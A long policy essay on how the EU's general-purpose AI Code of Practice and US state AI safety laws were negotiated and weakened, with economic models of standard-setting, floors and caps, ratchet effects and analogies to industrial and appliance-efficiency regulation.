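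How much negotiation weakened the rules on reviewing safety frameworks depends on which draft the final text is compared with. The November draft required a review every year. In December the drafters changed this to every six months and added a separate check, six months after a model's release, on whether the company had followed its own framework. Developers complained about paperwork. In March the drafters returned to yearly reviews and dropped the separate check, and the final text made past adherence part of the yearly review. This was a big concession to developers compared with the December draft, but hardly a change from the November one.

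### Reporting

The November draft required a developer to send the AI Office its safety report on a model before deciding to release it. Developers worried that this implied the office had to approve the model first. The drafters therefore made the report due by the time of release and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The final text also allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer acts in good faith and sends an interim report. This is weaker, because a regulator that sees the evidence on release day can't object before the public gets the model. The AI Office should at least know the company's general policy by then, since a developer must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the Code.

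Developers had to publish less with each version. The first draft had them publish their frameworks and their reports on each model, with redactions. Developers told the drafters that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, so the December draft let developers black out more commercial information or publish a shorter document instead. From March on, they had to publish only where this was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the final text allows summaries.

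According to the March notes, publishing such documents was already common practice in the industry, so the original requirement added little to what the leading developers were already doing. It would still have mattered if one of them had later wanted to stop publishing them.

Incident reporting rules mostly became stricter. The first two drafts had no fixed deadlines. The March draft introduced the limits of two to fifteen days, adapted from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It also required an update every four weeks until the company had resolved the incident, and raised the time companies must keep the records from 12 months to 36. The drafters dropped a line from the December draft that had let developers concentrate on the incidents easiest to identify.

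The drafters weakened the rules on reporting near misses more. The November draft required developers to report them to the AI Office, and the December draft only encouraged it. The March draft required developers to mention a near miss only when reporting a similar incident that had occurred. The AI Office may therefore never learn that a model almost helped someone shut down a power station if no similar attempt succeeds.

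### Did the companies water it down?

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded in the spring of 2025 that big technology companies had weakened the AI Code of Practice. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, in Euronews, summarises their investigation, which drew on interviews and lobbying papers. Model developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, and 15 American technology firms took part, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Civil society groups, publishers and smaller firms had far less access. In their workshops, they could mostly only use emojis to upvote questions and comments on a website. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

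A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the official documents. The drafters list workshops for providers as part of the process, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) again lists dedicated workshops for model providers and for member states. According to the same document, the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry. There was a decent reason to talk to developers separately, since they know things about their models that nobody else does.

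Unequal access doesn't prove influence, but the notes show that providers had some. The drafters attribute the later deadline for model reports, the looser rules on publication and the less frequent reviews mainly to providers' complaints. Providers complained at least as strongly about outside evaluation but got less of what they wanted. The campaign groups published their verdict before the final text came out, so it doesn't cover changes made in between.

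Industry mainly argued that the Code went beyond the law. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), agreed that the first draft added obligations that weren't in the AI Act. After the March draft, industry bodies still saw "serious issues", including "burdensome" outside assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

They had a point, since Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention outside evaluators or publication. It requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their systems against attack. The drafters defended outside evaluation by citing Recital 114, an explanatory passage in the Act that mentions external testing "as appropriate". They said they cut back the duty to publish to align the Code with the Act.

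This legal difference fits the outcomes quite well. Outside evaluation had some support in the text of the Act and survived. Near misses aren't serious incidents and discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced models, and the provisions on both were weakened. The drafters may have decided to give way for other reasons and then used a legal argument to justify it, but the published notes don't show whether they did.

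Some of the losses were also smaller than they looked. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged that the March draft had "considerably diluted" the safeguards of the first, and pointed to the weaker whistleblower protections and the shorter list of risks. The drafters had deleted most of the text on whistleblowers, but most of that text repeated an EU directive that applies anyway. The replacement, a short promise not to retaliate, also covers companies with fewer than 50 employees, which the directive doesn't.

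The drafters defend the Code by saying they had to make difficult trade-offs under challenging legal constraints. In a statement published with the final text, they called the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. But they also warned that whistleblowers still lacked adequate protection, and they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Code lets developers write their own justifications, and the office can't check them without enough skilled staff.

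### Who signed, and what happens to those who didn't

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the scope of the Act.

About two dozen companies signed the Code, but many of them had no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter required nothing of them. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how much the Code achieved. It is more significant that most of the leading Western developers accepted a text that made outside evaluation mandatory.

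Meta is still subject to the Act, and a company that complies by means other than the Code may face closer scrutiny from regulators, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright. A company that refuses to sign can therefore argue for its own methods, but it doesn't know whether the AI Office will accept them.

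The AI Office's enforcement powers, which began in August 2026, cover only new models for the first year. After that, they also cover models that were already on the market when the duties took effect, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

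### The American bargains

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, have an outside audit every year. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have been fined 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which is at least $10 million, or ten times the maximum under SB 53.

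Senator Scott Wiener somewhat weakened his AI safety bill, California's SB 1047, by accepting amendments that dropped a proposed state agency and stopped the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before harm had occurred or become imminent. Anthropic, which had asked for changes like these, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models based only on their size and cost and might give the public a false sense of security.

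Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 followed a year later. It does not ban releasing dangerous models, and lawmakers removed third-party audits from it shortly before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The main remaining requirement was to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the leading developers already had such frameworks.

New York went through a similar process, but the bargaining came after the vote. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it, which is common practice in New York. The agreed version follows SB 53 closely. It drops the ban and lowers the maximum penalties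 to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than California's law in a few places. For example, developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

Most of the New York law requires nothing new of a company that already complies with California's. This overlap helps explain why a second state could pass such a law, and it means that counting state laws would exaggerate how much American standards have tightened.

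Newer state bills concentrate on outside checks, which SB 53 lacks. Illinois's SB 315 includes annual independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic support California's SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would make auditors of AI systems register with the state and follow rules of conduct, so it regulates auditors more than developers. A developer that already pays for outside testing has little to lose from such bills, and may gain if its competitors have to start paying too.

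Politicians in Washington have mostly threatened the state laws rather than the companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make a strict one look less likely to last. The six companies that signed the White House accord in this setting had little reason to fear that refusing would lead to a federal law.

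### What bargaining theory gets right and wrong

| Instrument | Regulatory threat | Who drafted it | Level required | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (2025) | Very high: the AI Act applies anyway | Thirteen independent experts | State-of-the-art methods, but each developer sets its own acceptable risk | Evaluation before release, with exemptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the Act |
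| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Strong support in the legislature, but not from the governor | State legislators | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yearly audit | 10% of training cost, 30% if repeated |
| SB 53 (2025) | Moderate: a stricter bill had passed once | State legislators, after expert advice | The developer's own framework | Disclosure only | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (as amended) | High: the stricter version had passed | State legislators, then the governor | Close to SB 53 | Disclosure only | $1 million, then $3 million |
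| White House accord (2026) | Low | White House and six companies | "Robust" internal controls | Independent assessment, no common method | None |

As theory predicts, the largest difference in the table is between the EU Code and the accord. The EU Code is backed by a binding statute and has detailed requirements and heavy penalties, while the accord has almost no threat behind it, vague wording and no penalty. The two governors' decisions also fit the theory. The laws could be only as strict as the governors would accept, and both accepted roughly the same thing, a published framework with modest fines.

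xAI's partial signature also makes sense. Because the Code has separate chapters, a company that disliked the copyright rules could still accept the safety rules. A single take-it-or-leave-it text might have lost xAI altogether, or forced the drafters to weaken the copyright chapter for everyone.

Theory predicts a range of overall strictness but is little help in predicting which requirements will survive. Nobody could have used it to predict that European developers would avoid a publication requirement, when most of them already published, but would have to accept outside evaluation, which they had fought. The Act's wording and the drafters' independence probably explain these outcomes better than the companies' costs do.

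The RAISE Act is also puzzling because the final law came out close to California's, even though the legislature had already passed a stricter version and the threat was therefore very credible. The most likely explanation is that the threat also depended on Hochul, who could have vetoed the bill, and the companies knew this.

In the accord, six companies facing hardly any threat promised an independent assessment that SB 53 doesn't require. In the simple model, developers keep their promises. But a company risks little by making a strict-sounding promise if it can quietly do less later and no regulator can fine it. The accord's clause on outside assessment may therefore be stricter on paper than California's but change less of what the companies do.

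## Do negotiated standards stop at current best practice?

Negotiated standards tend to settle close to the best techniques companies already use, though parts of the EU Code go further. Even a standard that only requires what the leading company already does can make the others a lot safer, provided it doesn't take away the leader's reasons to improve.

### Why bargaining favours existing techniques

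Companies have a hard time arguing against a technique that a competitor already uses, because it evidently works and the regulator can find out roughly what it costs. An untried technique might be unworkable, so a company can credibly object to it even when its own engineers expect it to succeed.

Suppose a regulator is considering two safeguards, each worth 50 to the public. One developer already uses the first, which costs 30. Nobody has tried the second, which will cost either 20 or 100, with equal probability. The developers know which, but they will say 100 either way, so the regulator has to rely on the average of 60. Because that exceeds the benefit of 50, it requires only the first safeguard, although half the time the second would have provided the same benefit for less. A trial could reveal the true cost, and so could a developer that had mastered the second safeguard and wanted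 its rivals to have to pay for it.

Existing techniques can come from other industries. The Code requires developers to decide who oversees risk, who manages it, who monitors that work and who checks it independently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that these rules reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. An AI developer could therefore object to the cost of this arrangement, but could hardly argue that its feasibility was unknown.

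A standard can also require more than any single company does, even if each requirement is already some company's practice. Henry Papadatos, who had given the drafters feedback, pointed out in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that no developer's framework comprehensively covered all four risks the Code names. For example, Anthropic's didn't address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. A standard that combines the best parts of each framework therefore requires every developer to do something extra.

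Papadatos also thought the Code went beyond current practice in how developers must analyse risk. Companies typically only compared a model's test results with a capability threshold. Under the Code, they must also work out the steps by which the model could cause a disaster, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

Prović (2025), an officer at the EU's AI Office, put more weight on continuity in *From Code to Compliance*, describing the Code as mainly formalising emerging international norms and giving them legal force. The two accounts are compatible, because developers had already accepted the general principles in voluntary agreements, but the Code's detailed rules went beyond what most of them were doing.

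### Floors and caps

A floor is a level that no company may fall below, and a cap is a level that a company has no reason to exceed. Hardly any law forbids extra safety, so caps are usually unintended. The same requirement can act as a floor for some companies and a cap for others.

Suppose five developers score 40, 55, 60, 70 and 80 on some measure of safety.

| Standard | Scores afterwards | Average | Lowest score |
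|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 55, 60, 70, 80 | 61 | 40 |
| Floor at 60 | 60, 60, 60, 70, 80 | 66 | 60 |
| Floor at 80 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Floor at 60 that also acts as a cap | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 |

Neither floor requires anyone to go above 80. But the floor at 80 raises the average by 19 points, nearly four times as much as the floor at 60, and the four weaker developers can meet it just by copying existing practices. A standard at current best practice is a poor choice only if 80 isn't safe enough, or if a stricter standard would have led someone to find a way to reach 90.

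In the last row, the two leading developers drop to 60, and the average is lower than it was without a standard. This could still be an improvement if the weakest developer is the main source of danger, since the lowest score has risen from 40 to 60. But if every developer's models contribute to the risk, the standard has made things slightly worse.

Whether the leaders slip back depends on why they scored 70 and 80. They may have wanted to attract cautious customers or avoid lawsuits. If customers start to treat compliance as proof of safety, or if courts accept it as a complete defence, the extra 10 or 20 points no longer serve that purpose. A leader that cares about safety for its own sake, or fears a public disaster, still has a reason to stay ahead.

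The drafters wrote the EU Code to set a minimum. They often put "at least" before "state-of-the-art", and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. This wording allows developers to do more but gives them no reason to.

### What the Code means by "state of the art"

In a recital to the AI Act, the European Union (2024) asked for codes of practice that "reflect the state of the art". The glossary of the final *Code of Practice* (2025) defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as whatever developers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, which means the companies collectively decide what it is.

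On this definition, the Code doesn't stop at current best practice. The definition includes research, so a university or a small testing firm could in principle raise the requirement by inventing a better method, even if no developer had adopted it.

But the Code requires state-of-the-art methods or better mainly for measuring risk: evaluating models, analysing how harm could come about, estimating its probability, and testing whether safeguards work. The safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to get around them. Since "appropriate" can mean ordinary best practice, the Code more clearly requires developers to use the newest methods for assessing risk than for reducing it.

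Prović reads the Code as requiring state-of-the-art safeguards too, though without describing which ones. The Code's recitals give this reading some support. In them, signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. "Conclusively" sets a strict test, but "often" leaves a developer room to argue that its case is different. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) also treats "appropriate" as the weaker term in EU security law. It describes the AI Act's use of that word for cybersecurity as surprising, because two related EU laws aim for the state of the art.

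The Code's examples of safeguards range from the routine to the speculative. Filtering training data, monitoring a model's outputs and training it to refuse certain requests are familiar techniques. The list also includes "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which for the largest models are still mostly a research goal. Their inclusion shows where the drafters hoped research would go, but no developer has to use them.

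A developer that departs from the listed security measures must use "alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives". The alternative only has to be as effective as the listed measure. The recitals describe more efficient alternatives as "meriting consideration for wider adoption". A developer's new method could therefore become what the regulator expects of all developers, which might benefit the developer if it sells the method.

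This clause keeps the list from blocking new techniques, but developers have little incentive to use the clause, because following the list spares them from having to justify their choice. A cautious legal department will probably prefer the listed measure unless the alternative saves a lot of money or the listed measure doesn't suit the company's systems.

### Whether the requirement rises as techniques improve

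Some of the Code's requirements become stricter automatically, such as the duty to keep a framework "at least state-of-the-art" through yearly reviews. A developer must also update a model's report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include a development that "materially improve[s] the state of the art of model evaluation methods". If a researcher publishes a much better test for dangerous biological knowledge, for instance, a developer may have to revisit a model that passed the old one.

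Developers must send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

Changing the list of security measures, by contrast, requires revising the text. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. The chairs had suggested the same interval and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. The European Union's AI Act also instructs the AI Office to encourage revisions "in light of emerging standards". CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* mentions new risks and enforcement experience as other possible reasons to revise the Code.

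Revising the Code would reopen the bargaining. The European Commission says it will invite signatories to sign an updated text, and that they can withdraw from the Code at any time. It also says the Code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act, which gives companies an argument against a much stricter second version. Signatories have already agreed to the automatic clauses, so their duties under those clauses can increase as the state of the art advances, without a new negotiation.

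### Who decides what the state of the art is

The developer first chooses its methods and then defends them to the AI Office. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). An account like this helps a regulator understand a company's practices, but it also encourages the regulator to treat them as normal.

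The AI Office can disagree, but it needs to know what other developers are doing. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), one set covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If several leading developers answer in detail, the office will be able to compare their unpublished methods. How well it uses the answers will depend on its staff, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

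Technical committees could take over some of this work. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety test for AI agents, argues that the standards bodies should continue to determine the state of the art but work faster. It also points out that nobody has yet requested a harmonised European standard for general-purpose models. For now, the AI Office has no list from a committee that it can use to assess developers.

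It also has no agreed way of ranking developers. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, says AI safety benchmarks are still in development. A developer can therefore claim to be at the forefront by citing a test that favours its own approach, and the regulator may struggle to disprove this.

Developers sometimes want comparisons with competitors to loosen their requirements instead. Under a "marginal-risk" clause, a developer may relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model, on the grounds that its own model would then add little danger. This argument has some logic, but if every framework contained such a clause, the least careful developer could lower the requirements for every developer.

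CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that signatories and the AI Office discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026. The AI Office would allow them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). This shows how much the state of the art depends on interpretation. Without changing the Code's text, the office took a position on a question that could decide how strict the Code is in practice.

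### Europe's best available techniques

Regulators of industrial pollution have tied legal duties to the best existing performance for much longer. Since the 1990s, EU law has required large plants such as power stations, refineries and steelworks to hold permits based on "best available techniques". A technique counts as "available" only if industry has developed it on a large enough scale to use it in that sector, under economically and technically viable conditions, so a method that works only in a laboratory doesn't qualify.

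For each industry, a working group negotiates a reference document that describes these techniques. Its members come from national governments, the industry, environmental groups and the Commission, and a bureau of the Joint Research Centre in Seville runs the process. The group collects data from existing plants and tries to reach a consensus on which techniques are best and how much pollution plants emit when using them. It records dissenting views if members support them with good arguments. National governments then vote on the main conclusions, which bind the authorities that issue permits.

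The conclusions usually give a range. For large existing power stations that burn pulverised hard coal, the 2017 conclusions set yearly average emissions of nitrogen oxides at 65 to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of flue gas. A permit could therefore allow 150 milligrams, more than twice the lower figure, and still comply. Authorities mostly chose the lenient end of such ranges, so permits often required only what a middling user of the best techniques could manage.

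The documents are also slow to change. The EU aims to revise each one within eight years, but it didn't replace the 2006 document for large power stations until 2017. Existing plants then had four years to comply, so just before the 2021 deadline some permits still reflected a fifteen-year-old description of the best techniques. If the leading plant improves by two points a year, a fifteen-year-old benchmark is 30 points behind it.

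A 2024 reform addressed the lenient permits and gave plants more time to try newer techniques. Authorities must now set the strictest limits that a plant can achieve with the best available techniques, after considering the whole range. An "emerging technique" is a new method that could protect the environment better, or equally well at lower cost. Plants may now test one for up to 30 months without meeting the usual limits, compared with nine months before. A plant that aims for the lower emissions an emerging technique makes possible can get six years to reach them instead of the usual four. A new innovation centre collects evidence on which techniques are nearly ready.

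These provisions give companies time to innovate but don't require them to. National governments had until July 2026 to put the reform into their own laws, so it is too early to tell how many plants will use the extra time.

The European system is well suited to spreading good techniques among tens of thousands of plants, but badly suited to demanding something that none of them can do. American car makers, by contrast, faced emission limits in the 1970s that existing cars couldn't meet, and responded with the catalytic converter. The European delays would also be much more harmful in AI, because a safeguard designed for one generation of models may be useless against the next, whereas a power station may run for forty years with the same basic equipment.

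### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan built a quicker system for energy efficiency, the Top Runner programme, which began in 1999 and covers products such as cars, air conditioners and refrigerators. For each category, officials identify the most efficient product on sale, allow for further technical progress where they expect it, and set the result as the target for every large manufacturer. Companies typically have three to ten years to meet it. Manufacturers, academics and consumer representatives sit on the committees that discuss the targets.

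The target applies to the average of what a company sells in a category, so a manufacturer can keep an inefficient refrigerator on the market if it sells enough efficient ones. The penalties are mild. The ministry can advise a company that misses its target, then publicise the failure, and finally order it to improve. Most large Japanese manufacturers have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a publicised failure.

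The government compared the improvement it had expected in the first rounds with what manufacturers achieved:

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Computers | 1997–2005 | 83.0% | 99.1% |

If a company's average product is better than the best one on sale a few years earlier, at least some of its new products must be better still. A target based on the current leader's level therefore doesn't have to stop progress there. In the five-developer example, this would be like requiring every developer to reach 80 within several years and the industry average reaching 85.

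But the figures don't show how much of this the programme caused. Officials measured computers by the power they needed for a given amount of computation, which was falling rapidly worldwide as chips improved. Air conditioners provide stronger evidence, because manufacturers made a very large improvement and almost exactly met the target. Refrigerators improved so much more than expected that the target alone can't explain the result.

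The 55 percent figure for refrigerators probably also overstates the improvement in people's homes. Japan revised its official test in 2006 because refrigerators used far more electricity in homes than in the laboratory. AI developers could even more easily improve a model's score on a safety benchmark without making the model safer, because they can train it on material that resembles the test.

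Even the seemingly mechanical step of identifying the best product is open to negotiation. When officials set fuel-economy targets for cars for 2015, they didn't count hybrids as the leaders because few people bought them yet. The choice was defensible, since a target based on hybrids would have forced every company to master a new and expensive technology. But it meant the "top runner" was the best conventional car.

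Averaging is the feature that carries over least well to AI. Electricity use adds up, so an efficient refrigerator can make up for a wasteful one. But if one of a developer's ten models helps someone build a biological weapon, the safety of the other nine does not reduce that harm.

### When there are only a few leaders

A standard based on the best performer is more fragile when there are few companies. If n companies' scores are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100, the expected gap between the best and the second best is 100/(n + 1). With 99 plants the expected gap is 1 point, so the standard would barely change if the best plant closed or withheld its results. With five developers it is nearly 17 points. In the earlier example, the benchmark falls from 80 to 70 if the leading developer leaves the market or the regulator never learns what that developer does.

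A leading developer can also influence the benchmark on purpose. One refinery among a hundred has little effect on a European reference document, but a frontier developer that introduces a better safeguard may by itself raise what the regulator expects of it, which is the source of the ratchet effect. The few leaders could keep the benchmark low by all delaying expensive safeguards. They wouldn't need a secret agreement, because each could see that the others were also delaying. However, a leader that wants to burden its rivals has a reason to raise the benchmark.

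A fairly small group of large manufacturers dominated many of Japan's appliance markets, but that didn't ruin Top Runner. It helped officials that anyone could buy a rival's refrigerator and measure its efficiency, and that customers saved money by choosing the more efficient one. But outsiders may not be able to see an AI developer's best safeguards. As Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers, the Code doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, so the AI Office may not see the company's most advanced model or the safeguards on it.

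Other developers may also be unable to copy what the leader does. European law counts an industrial technique as available only if an operator can reasonably get access to it. A safeguard that relies on one developer's private data or unpublished research might fail that test. The *Code of Practice* encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, which would make it fairer to hold them all to the leader's level. It doesn't require them to share their safeguards.

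With so few companies, there is also a greater chance that the best of them isn't good enough. A score of 80 only shows that the leader is safer than four others. Aviation regulators instead set limits based on how much harm they will tolerate. Papadatos cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, whatever the best airline or manufacturer currently achieves. He would like AI rules to move towards explicit limits like this, but accepts that they are hard to define for every risk while methods of managing AI risk are still immature.

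## When does a standard weaken the incentive to improve safety?

A safety standard can give a developer less reason to improve safety. A developer that invents a better safeguard may get only a stricter rule in return, and one that supplies a model to other companies may leave the safety work to them. Where tests are weak, a company may find it cheaper to fool them than to pass them honestly. Private inspectors may earn more by being careless. Researchers have modelled all of these problems and found possible remedies, although some are hard to apply to AI.

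### Improvements that bring stricter rules

Suppose a developer invents a filter that blocks weapons instructions more reliably than any filter now in use. If the regulator finds out, it may require every developer to use it. The inventor then has to keep paying for the filter, even if its customers don't care. A developer that expects this may hide a better filter or never look for one, a response known as the ratchet effect.

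A stricter rule can also help the inventor, if it costs competitors more. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) combines the two effects in one economic model. In an example with invented numbers, a rule requiring a new technique costs its inventor 3 and the only rival 8. The inventor wins customers from the weakened rival and earns an amount equal to half the rival's cost, or 4. After paying its own cost of 3, the inventor is 1 ahead, so it shows the technique to the regulator. If the rival could comply for 4, the inventor would gain only 2 and lose 1 overall, so it would hide the technique.

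Society would benefit more from the technique in the second case, because the same protection costs the two companies 7 in total instead of 11. However, the inventor keeps the technique secret in that case.

In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard, and the companies do research to make it cheaper to meet. The regulator then revises the standard based on the results, and the companies compete for customers. The ratchet effect arises because the regulator wants the best outcome for society as a whole. Once a company has made compliance cheaper, a stricter standard becomes worth its cost, so the regulator is tempted to break any earlier promise to leave the standard alone.

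Puller calculated the outcome for a monopolist and for two identical competitors, both when the regulator can commit to the standard it first announced and when it cannot. Research is measured in the model's own units.

| Industry | Can the regulator bind itself? | Pollution cut required | Research | Share of the possible benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Yes | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
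| One company | No | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two companies | Yes | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two companies | No | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist that expects the regulator to revise the standard does no research. With two competitors the problem nearly disappears, because if one firm holds back, the other might innovate and prompt the regulator to set a standard that the first can meet only at great expense. These results come from one set of assumed costs, and Puller cautioned that they are sensitive to such assumptions. Still, frontier AI has several competing developers, so the ratchet effect should be a smaller problem there than in a monopoly.

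The problem is worse if companies can easily copy each other. In the two-company case, research halves to 0.04 if two fifths of each company's new technology leaks to the other, and stops if four fifths does. AI developers publish a good deal of safety research and hire each other's staff, so the leakage may be large. Regulators therefore face a tradeoff, because sharing a safeguard lets everyone adopt it quickly but also removes the cost advantage that might have motivated someone to invent it.

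The incentive to do research also depends on how much compliance costs differ between companies. If compliance costs one company somewhat more than the other, the regulator in Puller's model eases the standard to keep both competitive, and the leader gains little from more research. If the gap is large, the leader does a lot of research in the hope of a standard so strict that its rival leaves the market. For part of this range, it does more research than it would under a regulator that could keep its promises. But a frontier developer that drove out its competitors this way would then be a monopolist, with no rivals left whose costs it could raise.

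The oil company Unocal came close to this strategy in California. In 1991 it showed the state's air regulator its research on cleaner petrol without mentioning that it had applied for a patent. The regulator then adopted rules that overlapped with important parts of the patent. In 1995 Unocal announced that it would collect royalties, which the courts set at 5.75 cents per gallon for refiners that infringed the patent. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused Unocal of hiding the patent to influence the rules. The patent protected Unocal from the copying that undermines innovation in Puller's model, but the regulator lost the chance to negotiate the price before other refiners came to depend on the formula. A regulator considering a developer's new safeguard should at least ask who owns it.

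One remedy for the ratchet effect is to promise that an improvement won't lead to a stricter rule for some years. In the example where revealing the technique costs the inventor 1, suppose customers would pay an extra 0.5 a year to the only company that has it. A three-year promise would earn the inventor 1.5, more than its loss of 1. But three years is a long time in AI, and the other developers would go without the safeguard until then. The EU Code gives inventors no such grace period, because its state-of-the-art requirements rise as soon as research improves.

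In Puller's model, both effects reverse under a pollution tax. When new technology makes it cheaper to cut pollution, the regulator lowers the tax, which benefits the inventor but also its rivals. Regulators can't easily tax AI risk this way because there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

Uncertainty about future rules can also encourage research. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* (Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, 1995) treats the threat of regulation as a policy itself and argues that a government sometimes does best to make a stricter standard possible but not certain. According to the paper's summary, the threat in such cases is credible, requires little information, and withstands later attempts to renegotiate it.

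The possibility of a strict rule can be enough to motivate research. For example, a strict rule might cost a developer 10, and research costing 2 might reduce this to 4. If the rule has a 40 percent chance of being adopted whatever the developer does, the developer expects to pay 4 without the research and 3.6 with it (2 plus 40 percent of 4). It therefore does the research, and there is still a 60 percent chance that nobody has to bear the cost of the rule.

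The ratchet effect returns if success makes the rule certain. The developer would then pay 6 after successful research, so it would rather do no research and expect to pay 4. In this example, the threat of a rule encourages research only if the chance of the rule after a success is below 50 percent. A government could try to keep the chance that low by basing its decision more on incidents or industry-wide progress than on what any one developer has invented.

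### Leaving the work to another company

Many AI products pass through at least two companies. A model maker trains a general-purpose model, and a downstream company adapts it into a product such as a medical chatbot. A regulator might prefer to regulate only the chatbot, because its risks are easier to identify than those of a model with thousands of uses. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak rule that applies only to the downstream company can make the finished product less safe.

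The simplest version of their game has one model maker, one downstream company and a single measure of safety. Let g be the level of safety at which the model maker hands over the model, and let f be the level of the finished product. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is proportional to f. Each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds. Suppose revenue is 4 per unit of safety, the companies have agreed on an equal split that stays fixed, and both cost coefficients are 1. The payoffs are then:

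- Model maker: 2f − g²
- Downstream company: 2f − (f − g)²

Without regulation, the downstream company adds one unit of safety and stops, because a further small improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. The model maker also adds one unit, for the same reason. The finished product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream company to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.6, which the companies already exceed. The model maker now knows that its customer must reach 1.6 even if the model maker does no safety work. It could then collect its half of the revenue, which is 3.2, at no cost. This is more than the 3 it was earning, so it stops investing. Safety falls to 1.6 and the downstream company's payoff falls to 0.64. Without the floor, the model maker would have had no reason to stop,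 because stopping would have reduced the product's safety to 1 and its own share to 2.

| Floor | Model maker adds | Downstream company adds | Final safety | Model maker's payoff | Downstream company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 downstream | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2.6 downstream | 0.32 | 2.28 | 2.6 | 5.10 | 0 |
| 1.3 upstream | 1.3 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.91 | 3.6 |
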